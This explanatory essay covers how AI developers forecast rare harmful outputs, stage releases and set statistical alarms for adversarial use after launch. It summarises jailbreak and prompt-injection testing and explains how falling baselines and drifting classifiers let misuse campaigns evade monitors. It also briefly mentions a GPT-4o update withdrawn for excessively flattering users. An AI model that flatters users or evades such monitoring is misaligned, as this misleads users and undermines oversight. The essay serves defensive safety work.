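Even a big evaluation is tiny compared with the number of messages a popular model receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a test with far fewer prompts than a large deployment to forecast how bad the deployment's worst prompt will be.

Jones and colleagues start by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it will show the unwanted behavior. A test of 1,000 prompts might include no successful attack, even though some prompts may have been much more likely to succeed than others. They use the ten highest probabilities to estimate how quickly the maximum rises as the number of prompts increases.

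They convert each probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores should roughly follow a straight line

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and a is negative because high scores are rare. In a deployment with n prompts, the worst one should be at about the level that only 1 in n prompts exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving gives

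−ln p<sub>n</sub> = C × n<sup>−k</sup>

where p<sub>n</sub> is the forecast probability for the worst of n prompts, k = −1/a and C = e<sup>b/a</sup>. So −ln p<sub>n</sub> shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 0.01% chance of producing weapons instructions, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If p is the worst prompt's chance, −ln p has shrunk to three quarters of its earlier value. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a 0.56% chance, and the worst of 100,000 will have a 2.1% chance.

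Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using AI-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests of the worst prompt, the forecast was too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

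A factor of ten either way is still a wide margin. Most of these tests also measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, instead of the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller test that used the model's full answers, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Their largest deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the test, so extrapolating to billions of messages goes well beyond their evidence.

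#### The assumption of a fixed mix

The forecast assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, meaning that people will send more prompts after release but not different kinds. Jones and colleagues say that a small trial with real users can partly address a mismatch but doesn't handle changes over time. They also acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model, and their experiments didn't include such adaptation.

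The method can account for growth in the number of attacks. If nearly all the worst prompts are adversarial, the developer can set n to the number of adversarial prompts. Suppose all the test prompts in the illustration above were adversarial. If adversarial prompts rose from 20,000 in launch week to 40,000 in a later week, the forecast for the worst one would rise from about 0.9% to 1.3%.

Fitting the line to a random sample of all traffic would work much worse. If 0.2% of traffic is adversarial, a test of 1,000 prompts would include about two attacks. Most of the ten highest scores would then come from ordinary prompts, so the line might miss the steeper risk from attacks. Stratified sampling also helps here because it lets the developer fit a separate line to the adversarial prompts.

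New methods of attack break the assumption. If someone discovers a universal jailbreak in month three, prompts that had almost no chance of working can start to usually work. A line fitted to earlier scores would not predict that jump. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment. This would make the forecast less vulnerable to changes in what people send, but it could account for a new jailbreak only after someone had used it.

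### Which mix to report

A single failure rate can't describe both launch week and month six, so a developer should report separate rates for the mix of sessions it expects in launch week, for steady use and for a deliberately severe case. The numbers in this table are invented, including the 0.001% failure rate for ordinary sessions, which is the same throughout.

| Mix | Sessions per week | Adversarial share | Failure rate in adversarial sessions | Failures per 100,000 sessions | Failures per week |
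|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2 million | 1% | 2% | 21 | 420 |
| Steady use | 20 million | 0.2% | 2% | 5 | 1,000 |
| Severe case | 20 million | 1% | 20% | 201 | 40,200 |

A developer can use the launch and steady-use mixes to estimate how many failures its reviewers will face each week, and to avoid panicking when the first week's failure rate is four times the rate it expects later. It should take the launch share from its own previous launches if it can. Meta's 26% for BlenderBot 3 would be a poor default because it relies on a loose definition.

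The severe case, in which a jailbreak spreads during steady use and makes attacks five times as common and ten times as successful, should carry more weight in the decision to release. The tenfold increase is plausible because the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested had about that effect on questions about illegal activity. A developer that would find the resulting 40,200 failures a week intolerable needs a way to block such a jailbreak quickly, even if its average number of failures is acceptable.

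The severe case should also include a test against persistent attackers, because a per-session rate doesn't show what one determined person can do over many attempts. OpenAI tested Astra with automated attackers that adjusted their strategy over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt within a given budget. The security company Gray Swan also tested Astra against malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

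The developer should publish separate failure rates for adversarial and ordinary sessions, along with the shares it assumed in each of the three mixes. Averaging the mixes into one number would hide how the failure rate depends on the share of adversarial sessions. If that share is 3% at launch instead of the assumed 1%, readers can use the separate rates to calculate that the expected rate based on testing was 61 failures per 100,000 sessions, not 21, and check whether the model is failing more often than that.

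## Staging a release

In a staged release, a developer opens the model to successively larger or less vetted groups and watches each one before admitting the next. This lets it check its assumptions about launch week on a small group before the public has access. The main difficulty is that early users, such as people the company invites or who pay $100 a month, may attack the model much less than the public will, so the developer may learn little about the next stage from a quiet first one.

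In 2019 OpenAI tried an early form of staging with GPT-2, a text generator, by releasing larger versions over time instead of gradually adding users. It released the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, about twelve times the size of the first, in November. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI didn't have to guess whether the first users resembled later ones. But the early versions produced weaker text, and a propagandist with no use for the smallest might still have wanted the largest. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it couldn't see what people did with the copies they downloaded.

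OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 to progressively larger groups of users. It began with a limited number of trusted people in April 2022. In May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced that OpenAI would add up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist. According to a timeline from OpenAI (2022), the company began charging for a beta version in July, which let it admit more than a million people, and had dropped the waitlist by September. The weekly admissions could have added only about 10,000 people by the end of July, so the beta expanded access roughly a hundredfold.

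### Whom to admit first

The safest users to admit first often reveal the least about adversarial use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing. In early June, it announced that it was extending the program to about 150 more organizations, according to a copy of its home page that Robelk1 posted in *Fable 5 is nothing besides expensive loops*. On June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

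This order gives defenders a chance to repair their software before attackers get similar tools. However, it provides almost no evidence about whether Fable 5's safeguards will resist jailbreaks, because a partner who is allowed to ask Mythos 5 for a working exploit has no reason to jailbreak it. Even after a year without incidents among the partners, Anthropic would still have depended on hired testers and bounty hunters for that evidence.

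OpenAI released Dots first to subscribers on a more expensive plan. Dots are AI agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI made them available in September to subscribers paying $100 a month for ChatGPT Pro, and on December 2 to those paying $20 for Plus. OpenAI described the Pro users as "really eager early adopters".

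It's hard to predict which way this selection would bias the results. A $100 fee probably keeps out many people who just want to see an agent do something stupid, but it wouldn't stop a successful criminal group. Eager experts may also probe more skillfully than the average subscriber. The lower price makes bans less effective, because a banned user can buy five Plus subscriptions for the price of one Pro subscription. Meta's quiet BlenderBot 3 trial is some evidence that selection matters.

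A lottery would give a more representative first group. If a developer opened a new model to a random 1% of its existing accounts, the other 99% could serve as the control group that most launches lack. The lottery would still miss newcomers attracted by the launch, and some attackers would probably borrow or buy access from the winners. It would also admit few skilled attackers, so the developer should pay skilled testers to attack the same system at the same time and label their sessions separately.

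### How many people to admit

Suppose that 100,000 sessions by invited users produce no severe event, such as usable help with a major cyberattack. The true rate could still be above zero, because the developer might have been lucky. If each session independently has a chance p of producing a severe event, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with a quiet stage, we set this equal to 5% and solve for p. For large n, the answer is approximately

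p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if there are no events in n trials, 3/n is an upper bound on the true rate with 95% confidence. For 100,000 invited sessions without a severe event, the bound is 3 per 100,000. If the public then has 10 million sessions and behaves exactly like the invited group, the developer can rule out more than about 300 severe events, but it can't rule out 200.

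After a quiet stage, the bound on events in the next stage is three times the factor by which sessions grow. Doubling the number of sessions gives a bound of 6 events, a tenfold increase gives 30, and a hundredfold increase like DALL-E 2's gives 300. The developer can choose the size of each step by deciding how many events it could tolerate. If it couldn't tolerate even one, no schedule of quiet stages will be enough, and it needs other evidence that the safeguards work.

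The bound gets much worse if the public attacks more often. Suppose that severe events arise only in adversarial sessions, which make up 0.1% of the invited sessions but 1% of the public ones. The first stage then contained only 100 relevant trials, so as many as 3% of adversarial sessions could end in a severe event. The public will have 100,000 adversarial sessions, which raises the bound to 3,000 events. In general, the bound is

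3 × (N / n) × (s<sub>P</sub> / s<sub>I</sub>)

where N and n are the numbers of public and invited sessions, and s<sub>P</sub> and s<sub>I</sub> are the adversarial shares in each group. Inviting more people of the same kind is a slow way to lower it. To get the bound down to 30, the developer would need 10 million quiet invited sessions, as many as the public will have.

Adding paid testers is far cheaper. If they run 10,000 adversarial sessions without a severe event, the bound falls to about 30. The table compares these cases using invented numbers.

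| What the first stage contained | Highest plausible rate | Bound for 10 million public sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 sessions, with the public assumed to behave the same way | 3 per 100,000 sessions | 300 |
| 100,000 sessions, of which 100 were adversarial | 3 per 100 adversarial sessions | 3,000 |
| The same sessions plus 10,000 by paid attackers | 3 per 10,000 adversarial sessions | 30 |

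The last row assumes that the testers are as good at attacking as the public and try the same range of methods. If they only repeat old jailbreaks, their 10,000 sessions could be worth much less than the table suggests.

The calculation also treats every session as independent. If five people ran all 100 adversarial sessions, the developer has learned about only five people's methods, and the true uncertainty is much larger than calculated. Counting users instead of sessions avoids part of this problem. If none of 1,000 invited users causes a severe event, up to 0.3% of such users might still do so over a similar period, or 3,000 in a million.

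Undetected events weaken the bound further. If the developer's monitoring catches half of severe events, a stage with no detected events gives a bound twice as high, or 6,000 in the second row of the table.

The same rule applies to hours spent searching for a jailbreak. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran an outside bug bounty that found no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours. If every hour has the same chance of success, the true rate could still be as high as one per 333 hours. If the public then spent 10,000 hours searching, the developer couldn't rule out 30 discoveries, though many might be of the same jailbreak. Anthropic also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief test, so the bounty's result doesn't prove that none existed.

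### How long each stage should last

Each widening of access starts another launch period for the people it admits. Suppose a developer admits 1,000 people a week for ten weeks and then a million at once. Everyone has one session a week, and as in the earlier example about newcomers, 2% of sessions are adversarial in a person's first week and 0.5% afterward.

In week 10, the developer would see 65 adversarial sessions out of 10,000, or 0.65%. In week 11, it would see about 20,000 out of just over a million, or 2%. Adversarial sessions would have grown about three hundredfold, while users grew about a hundredfold. A week later, if nobody else joined, adversarial sessions would drop to about 5,000. These numbers are made up, but if adversarial use surges among new users, admitting them gradually will always look calmer than admitting them all at once.

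A stage should last longer than the surge it causes. The developer can follow everyone who joined in the same week, wait until their adversarial share has stopped falling for several weeks, and then allow extra time to find misuse that its monitoring missed at first. Finding a careful criminal group could take months. Few companies will wait that long, so the next step should be small enough that some undetected misuse is tolerable.

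GPT-6 Astra had a very short first stage. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI opened it to a limited set of organizations on September 3 and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days". The version for those users would refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks. A few days may be enough to find a server problem or an obvious failure, but a launch surge lasts longer. In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, nobody got through all eight questions until after the fifth day.

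Dots stayed with Pro subscribers for about nine weeks, which is a more useful length for a stage. *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also trying them on the Plus tier by November 20. But an agent's features can have much shorter stages. OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), a Ukrainian edition of its release notes, dates the launch of Wallet to November 13. Wallet lets a Dot pay for purchases once the user has approved the merchant, items and total. OpenAI gradually offered it to adult Pro subscribers in the United States, then extended it to American Plus subscribers on December 2. Fraud involving Wallet had less than three weeks to appear before Plus subscribers got access, and a bank customer might take longer than that to dispute a charge.

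The length of a stage also affects which records are still available when it ends. Anthropic keeps traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least 30 days to detect misuse, including attacks spread across many requests, and deletes it after that in almost all cases. A developer with a similar policy and a two-month stage needs to have people label a sample of the first week's sessions before it deletes them, or it will have nothing to compare the eighth week with.

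### What must be seen before widening access

Developers usually describe their conditions for widening access in terms that are hard to check. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it learned more and gained confidence in its safety system. Anthropic said it would make Mythos-level capabilities generally available once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give more organizations Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". None of these statements includes a numerical threshold for holding back the next stage.

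Capacity is often an easier condition to identify. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company started Dots with Pro users because the agents needed a lot of computing power and because a limited rollout would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used them. When OpenAI widened access, it credited improvements in efficiency and told reporters it had also made Dots more reliable and capable. Anthropic likewise staged Fable 5's inclusion in its subscription plans because demand was uncertain. Limited capacity can give a developer useful time to observe, but there is no reason to expect the safety evidence to be ready at the same time as the new computers.

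The published results differ greatly from one release to another.

| Release | First stage | Next stage | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Smallest version, open to everyone | Larger versions over nine months | OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse but couldn't observe private copies |
| DALL-E 2 | Trusted users | Up to 1,000 new users a week, then more than a million | Rates of flagged and confirmed images from the first stage |
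| Mythos and Fable | Selected cyber defenders | Fable for the public, with safeguards | Results of attacks on Fable's safeguards, and how often they triggered |
| Dots | Pro subscribers | Plus subscribers | General statements about reliability; neither Forlini nor Ortiz reports a misuse rate |

The figures for DALL-E 2 are the closest thing to a measured result from the first stage of a release. By the time OpenAI began admitting users weekly, people had created more than 3 million images. Automated systems and users had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that were downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. That is fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images.

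The rate covers only images that people downloaded or shared, but The Decoder applied it to all 3 million images and concluded that 450 had broken the rules. If people downloaded or shared only a tenth of the images, the number of confirmed violations would be under 45. Neither figure includes violations that nobody flagged. OpenAI had also asked the first users not to share photorealistic images with faces, which probably kept some of the most troublesome images out of the count.

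These rates are still useful for planning. In September, users were creating more than 2 million images a day. If they had downloaded or shared 2 million images a day and the flag rate had stayed just under 0.05%, reviewers would have faced nearly 1,000 flags a day, about 300 of them real violations. Before opening the beta, OpenAI could have checked whether it had enough reviewers for that many flags. But it couldn't have learned from the rates whether a million newcomers would behave like the trusted users, and the September timeline includes no new flag rate for comparison.

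Anthropic published much more about its tests of Fable 5 than about the earlier stages of its release. One outside partner tried harmful cyber requests, some using 30 public jailbreaking techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Anthropic also reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Since the classifiers also catch many harmless requests, that figure is a better measure of inconvenience to users than of adversarial use.

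A developer could set better conditions before the first stage begins, such as 10,000 sessions by skilled attackers without a severe event, a stable share of adversarial use among users who joined at the same time, and a review wait of less than a day. It should also test its monitoring by having staff carry out realistic attacks without warning the reviewers. If the reviewers catch all 30 attacks, the miss rate could still be about 10% under the rule of three.

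The conditions should apply to the system that the next group will use. In September, OpenAI (2026) said that GPT-6 Astra powered Dots. By December, OpenAI was sending some tasks to cheaper models, so some of the evidence from the first stage came from a different system. On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus users and to several European countries, gave American Plus users Wallet, and let Dots sign in to websites through password managers. If misuse rises that month, it will be hard to tell which change caused it. Introducing the changes a few weeks apart, or withholding each new feature from a random group, would make the cause much easier to find.

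### When to reverse

Reversing a stage is easier if the developer has decided in advance what would trigger it. One severe event shouldn't automatically end a release, because it changes the statistics less than people might expect. One event in 100,000 sessions raises the 95% upper bound on the number of events in 10 million similar sessions from 300 to about 470. Whether other people could repeat the event matters more. A universal jailbreak that anyone can copy justifies a much faster response than a failure that investigators can't reproduce after hundreds of attempts.

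The mildest response is to stop admitting new users while the developer investigates, which keeps them from adding to the problem. If that isn't enough, the developer can disable the affected feature or send those requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5 already does. It should withdraw the whole model if it can't isolate the dangerous capability, or if the harm would be too great while it works on a repair. For an agent like a Dot, the developer also needs to stop tasks already in progress, since the agent could keep acting after the user loses access.

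A developer can partly reverse a release only if it knows who its users are. In June, a US order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. A developer that records each user's release stage, region and level of vetting can narrow access without shutting out its most trusted customers.

Such records would not have helped with GPT-2, because OpenAI couldn't recall a downloaded copy. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should run the earlier stages on its own servers, where it can still withdraw the model. Publishing the weights still needs stronger evidence than the earlier stages.

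### Whether waiting is worth it

Delaying a release hurts people who would never attack anything. Suppose a developer could prevent 30 severe events by holding back 10 million sessions a week for four weeks. It would give up 40 million sessions, or about 1.3 million for each event prevented. That would be a bad trade if the events were offensive pictures, but a good one if they were successful attacks on hospitals. In practice, the estimate of 30 would be very uncertain, and some of those users would do the same work with another model.

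Delaying general release gave Glasswing partners a head start on attackers, but a small software company outside the program had to wait, and its systems may need the help more. The head start also shrinks if another developer releases a similar model without restrictions. These are good reasons to admit more defenders quickly, but weaker reasons to open the unrestricted version to everyone, because attackers would get it on the same day. Anthropic planned a program through which cybersecurity organizations could apply for access.

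A developer can also release early with overly broad safeguards and loosen them later. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, so most users got nearly the full model at once, while biologists had to wait months before they could use it for many of their questions. This is probably better than delaying the release for everyone, provided the classifiers cover the dangerous requests.

Another argument against long early stages is that testers and invited users miss failures that only broad use reveals. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) supports the point about testers. Microsoft's experts attacked its search chatbot in many rounds before a waitlist preview, but the company says it learned during the preview that very long chats could make the replies repetitive or change their tone. It then limited chat length.

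The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI gave an early version of the image generator to a small group of users and analyzed more than 100,000 of their requests. About 3,500 images showed public figures, sometimes when the user hadn't named one. In response, OpenAI added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a classifier that checked the finished images.

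The trial also exposed a weakness in the classifier for sexual images. Its score is the percentage chance that it ranks a random sexual image above a random harmless one, so 50 is no better than guessing. An early version scored 98.4 on images from expert attackers but only 63.7 on images from the trial. After OpenAI improved it, the scores rose to 98.8 and 85.1. A developer that tested only with experts would have missed how poorly the early version performed on ordinary users' images.

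But the failures in these two cases were discovered during limited releases, so neither case shows that a developer must release a model to everyone to find its important failures. Rarer failures do take more sessions to find. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions, and about 3 million for one that happens once in a million. The developer can reasonably let the public find rare replies that are strange but harmless, but paying skilled people to look for replies that help with a biological weapon is quicker and much safer.

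## Setting baselines and alarms after release

After releasing a model, its developer can count adversarial sessions every day. To tell whether a day's count is unusual, the developer needs a baseline, the count it would expect at that point after release. A baseline that relies only on the first week can be far too high or far too low for month six, even though that week supplies plenty of data.

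### Why the first week isn't enough

Suppose curious people start 18,000 adversarial sessions on release day, and their daily total then halves every four days. Persistent users start another 2,000 a day. After t days, the total is

A(t) = 18,000 × 2<sup>−t/4</sup> + 2,000 × g<sup>t/7</sup>

where g is the factor by which persistent traffic grows each week. If that traffic stays flat, g is 1, and if it grows by 10% a week, g is 1.1. The table shows the daily total in both cases, using these invented numbers.

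| Days after release | Persistent traffic stays flat | Persistent traffic grows 10% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 7 | 7,400 | 7,600 |
| 14 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| 28 | 2,100 | 3,100 |
| 91 | 2,000 | 6,900 |
| 182 | 2,000 | 23,800 |

Launch week averages about 13,400 sessions a day whether persistent traffic stays flat or grows. That is more than six times the later level if it stays flat, but only 56% of the level after 26 weeks if it grows.

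Studying launch week more closely wouldn't help much. The two totals differ by 2% on its last day, and the ordinary difference between a weekday and a weekend could easily be larger. In the growing case, the total keeps falling until about day 25, although persistent traffic has been rising since release. On day 20, a manager would see a reassuring decline in both cases.

If the curious sessions halve every four days, the totals differ by more than 40% by day 28, so a month of data could separate them. The gap would be only 14% if those sessions halved every two weeks. Nobody has published a measured halving time for adversarial traffic, and bans could produce a similar decline.

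### What to compare each week with

For every session, a developer should record the number of days since the model's release and since that user first had access. Patches and news coverage tend to affect everyone on the same date, while curiosity probably depends more on how long each person has had the model.

Recording both ages lets the developer adjust the baseline when the mix of users changes. At the rates in the earlier newcomer example, 2% in a user's first week and 0.5% afterward, the developer should expect 65,000 adversarial sessions in a week with 1 million sessions from newcomers and 9 million from everyone else. If a successful advertisement doubles the sessions from newcomers, the expected number rises to 85,000. An alarm that still compared the total with 65,000 would go off even though neither group's rate had changed.

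The best comparison for a model's third week is usually the third week of earlier models. Public health agencies do something similar with seasonal diseases. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* describes a method used for a chart in the main US weekly bulletin on disease. The method compares recent cases with the same period in each of the previous five years and the periods just before and after it, which gives 15 past totals. A developer with five previous launches could compare week 3 of a new launch with weeks 2, 3 and 4 of each earlier one, and see how much launches normally vary.

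One model's launch may attract ten times as many people as the last, so a developer comparing launches should look at the share of use that is adversarial as well as the amount. It should also run the same safety classifier on stored samples from each launch, because otherwise it could mistake a change in the classifier for a change in how people use the model.

A company launching its first product has no earlier launches from which to set a baseline. Hospitals in New South Wales, Australia, faced a similar problem with a new system that monitored emergency departments for outbreaks. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system* reports that the system missed outbreaks of diarrhea and whooping cough, which showed the risk of relying on a short early baseline. A short baseline could still be useful, but only if no epidemic occurred while the system was collecting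 it, and launch week is more like starting the system during an epidemic.

### Adding up small excesses

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* that developers need alarms that monitor deployed models continuously, because users, prompts and the models themselves keep changing. A sensitive alarm goes off too often by chance, but a less sensitive one takes longer to detect a real change.

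A common method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page of Cambridge University published in 1954. It adds up small daily excesses until chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

C<sub>t</sub> = max(0, C<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>t</sub> − K)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the count on day t, μ<sub>t</sub> is the baseline for that day, and K is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. The sum C<sub>t</sub> can't go below zero, so a quiet month can't cancel out a later rise. The alarm goes off when C<sub>t</sub> exceeds a threshold H.

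Suppose steady traffic averages 2,000 adversarial sessions a day, with a standard deviation of 100, and the developer sets K to 50 and H to 500. A new fraud campaign then adds 100 sessions a day. The sum grows by about 50 a day, the 100 extra sessions minus K, so it reaches H and sets off the alarm after about 10 days. A simpler alarm that goes off on the first day above 2,300 sessions, three standard deviations over the baseline, would take 44 days on average.

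In this example, CUSUM raises the alarm sooner than the simpler rule without giving more false alarms. If daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve, CUSUM gives a false alarm about every two and a half years, and the simpler rule about every two years. Real traffic fits these assumptions less closely, so both rules would probably go off more often.

Small changes take much longer to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a company hosting AI models starts giving worse answers. It reports that the detection delay grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the change. In the fraud example, a campaign of 50 sessions a day would take about 30 days to detect, even if the developer reset K and H for the smaller change and kept the same false alarm rate.

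### How a falling baseline hides a campaign

CUSUM depends on a well-chosen baseline. In the launch example with flat persistent traffic, a new campaign that adds 3,000 sessions a day from day 10 would bring that day's total to about 8,200, well below the launch-week average of 13,400. If the developer uses that average as its baseline, the sum stays at zero and the campaign can continue indefinitely without triggering an alarm. In the example where persistent traffic grows by 10% a week, the total wouldn't pass 13,400 again for about 20 weeks.

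Using the most recent week as the baseline also works poorly. One method in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* raises an alarm when a day's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the previous seven days. On day 14 of the launch example, the expected total is 3,600 sessions, but the previous week's mean is 5,400. The steep decline also inflates the standard deviation, so the alarm threshold is about 9,100. A campaign could add 5,500 sessions a day, more than all other adversarial traffic, without triggering the alarm.

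Another version excludes the two most recent days so that the start of an outbreak doesn't raise the baseline. When traffic is falling, this makes the problem worse, because the remaining days are older and busier.

The developer therefore needs a baseline that falls along with expected traffic. *A Simulation-Based Study on the Comparison of Statistical and Time Series Forecasting* tested several ways to detect disease outbreaks and found that trend-adjusted versions of CUSUM did better than other versions, particularly when the data had trends and yearly seasonal patterns.

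The adjustment has to be fairly accurate. If curious sessions halve every four days but the developer expects them to halve every five, its baseline for day 10 will be about 1,300 sessions too high. A campaign of that size would then bring the total only up to the baseline.

Dividing the traffic is a better way to deal with this uncertainty than increasing the allowance K during the first month. If most curious users ask for offensive jokes and the campaign asks for malware, a separate alarm for malware requests will have a much lower baseline and can detect the campaign sooner. In *Outbreak detection algorithms for seasonal disease data*, which tested alarms on records of Ross River virus in Australia, a larger allowance made outbreaks that built up slowly harder to detect.

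### How long a real change took to detect

An alarm that works in a made-up example may be much slower on real data. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested one on 137,154 posts from a large Reddit forum, dated December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy began to rise almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Seeking emotional support isn't adversarial use, but an alarm for misuse would also have to catch gradual changes that start with a release.

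Their alarm works like a gambler betting that a topic has become more common. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and after each day's posts the total becomes

W<sub>t</sub> = W<sub>t−1</sub> × [1 + λ<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>)]

where x<sub>t</sub> is the share of that day's posts on the topic, μ<sub>0</sub> is 5% above its past share, and λ<sub>t</sub> is the size of the bet. If the topic hasn't grown beyond μ<sub>0</sub>, the gambler can't expect to make money. The chance that W ever reaches 10 is then at most 10%, even if the test runs forever. So a developer can check the result every day without pushing the chance of a false alarm above that limit.

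A test that began on GPT-4o's release day raised an alert on October 20, 2024, after 160 days, assuming only one topic was monitored. If 64 topics had shared the same 10% limit, the alert would have come on December 16, after 217 days. Both dates were months before April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively and the model's behavior became a public controversy.

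The result is encouraging, but Dai and colleagues chose to test therapy after seeing it had grown. A developer in May 2024 might not have thought to watch it. Five to seven months is also too slow for detecting a fraud campaign.

Part of the delay may come from the size of the bets. Dai and colleagues capped λ at 1, so the gambler makes very little money on a rare topic. If a developer used this cap to monitor an adversarial share that doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, with one observation a day, the alert would take more than three years. Larger bets would keep the same guarantee as long as W could never become negative. If the bets were half the maximum this rule allows, the alert would take about a week.

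Another weakness of early baselines is that their categories may not fit later use. Dai and colleagues used software to sort posts into topics, starting with a set drawn from the forum's first 16 weeks. One of those topics was using ChatGPT as a therapist, but no test using that early version of the topic raised an alert. They suggest that it didn't fully capture what later posts about therapy were like. A developer that defines its misuse categories from launch traffic could miss a new form of misuse for the same reason, even if its expected counts are accurate.

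Posts about jailbreak prompts and techniques fell from 3.8% of the forum in March 2023 to 0.4% in November 2025. This is good evidence that jailbreaks became a smaller part of public discussion there, but not that people attempted fewer of them, since a jailbreak may no longer seem worth a post.

### Correcting the flag rate

So far, the examples have assumed that the developer can count adversarial sessions correctly. In practice it counts flags from an imperfect safety classifier. If p is the true adversarial share, the share of sessions flagged is

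flag rate = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The first part is the adversarial sessions that the classifier catches, and the second is the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives

p = (flag rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use this correction for imperfect medical tests.

Suppose 0.2% of sessions are adversarial and the classifier misses 10% of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it flags about 280 of every 100,000 sessions, of which 180 are adversarial. If the developer makes the classifier stricter and the false positive rate rises to 0.5%, it flags about 680, even if it catches the same 180. The share of sessions flagged rises from about 0.3% to 0.7%, although users' behavior hasn't changed.

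The formula gives 0.2% in both cases, but only if the developer uses the new false positive rate. With the old rate, the developer would calculate a share of 0.64% and might start looking for a campaign that doesn't exist. Anthropic's changes to Fable 5's classifiers could have caused this kind of mistake, making the estimated share too high or too low.

#### When adversarial sessions are rare

The correction works much better for common problems than for rare ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate what share of skills (add-on packages for AI agents) had security weaknesses. The classifier flagged 26.1% of them. In a check of 200 skills, it had caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and cleared 129 of the other 137. The corrected estimate was 26.5%.

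The same classifier would be nearly useless for measuring an adversarial share of 0.2%. It would flag about 6% of sessions, and 97% of those flags would be false. The check on 137 harmless items is also too small, because it leaves the false positive rate uncertain by about four percentage points either way, which is 20 times the share the developer wants to measure.

A developer needs far more than 1,000 harmless sessions to measure a false positive rate near 0.1%. Checking 1,000 would produce about one false flag, which is too few to tell a rate of 0.1% from 0.5%. Checking 100,000 would produce about 100, and the remaining uncertainty would move the estimated adversarial share by about 0.02 percentage points either way, or roughly a tenth of its value.

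*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) offers a way around part of this problem. It used an AI model to find documented pregnancies and fetal harm in police reports of car crashes. Only about one in a thousand reports contains such a case, so even a slightly imperfect classifier would produce more false positives than real cases. The study therefore applied the correction only within the set of reports that an earlier stage had selected, 78% of which were real cases. A developer could select suspicious sessions with a broad filter and apply the correction within that set, but would still need to check how many adversarial sessions the filter missed.

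The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and measured the model's errors on 164 pairs before applying the correction to 65,704. None of the 164 pairs came from two human reviewers, so the study had to assume the same error rates for those pairs, which it calls plausible but untested. The assumption is less plausible for adversarial traffic, because attackers change their methods when a classifier blocks them.

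### Classifiers that fall behind

Piet, Huang and colleagues measured how a detector's errors change as new jailbreaks appear. Their dataset, *JailbreaksOverTime*, covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

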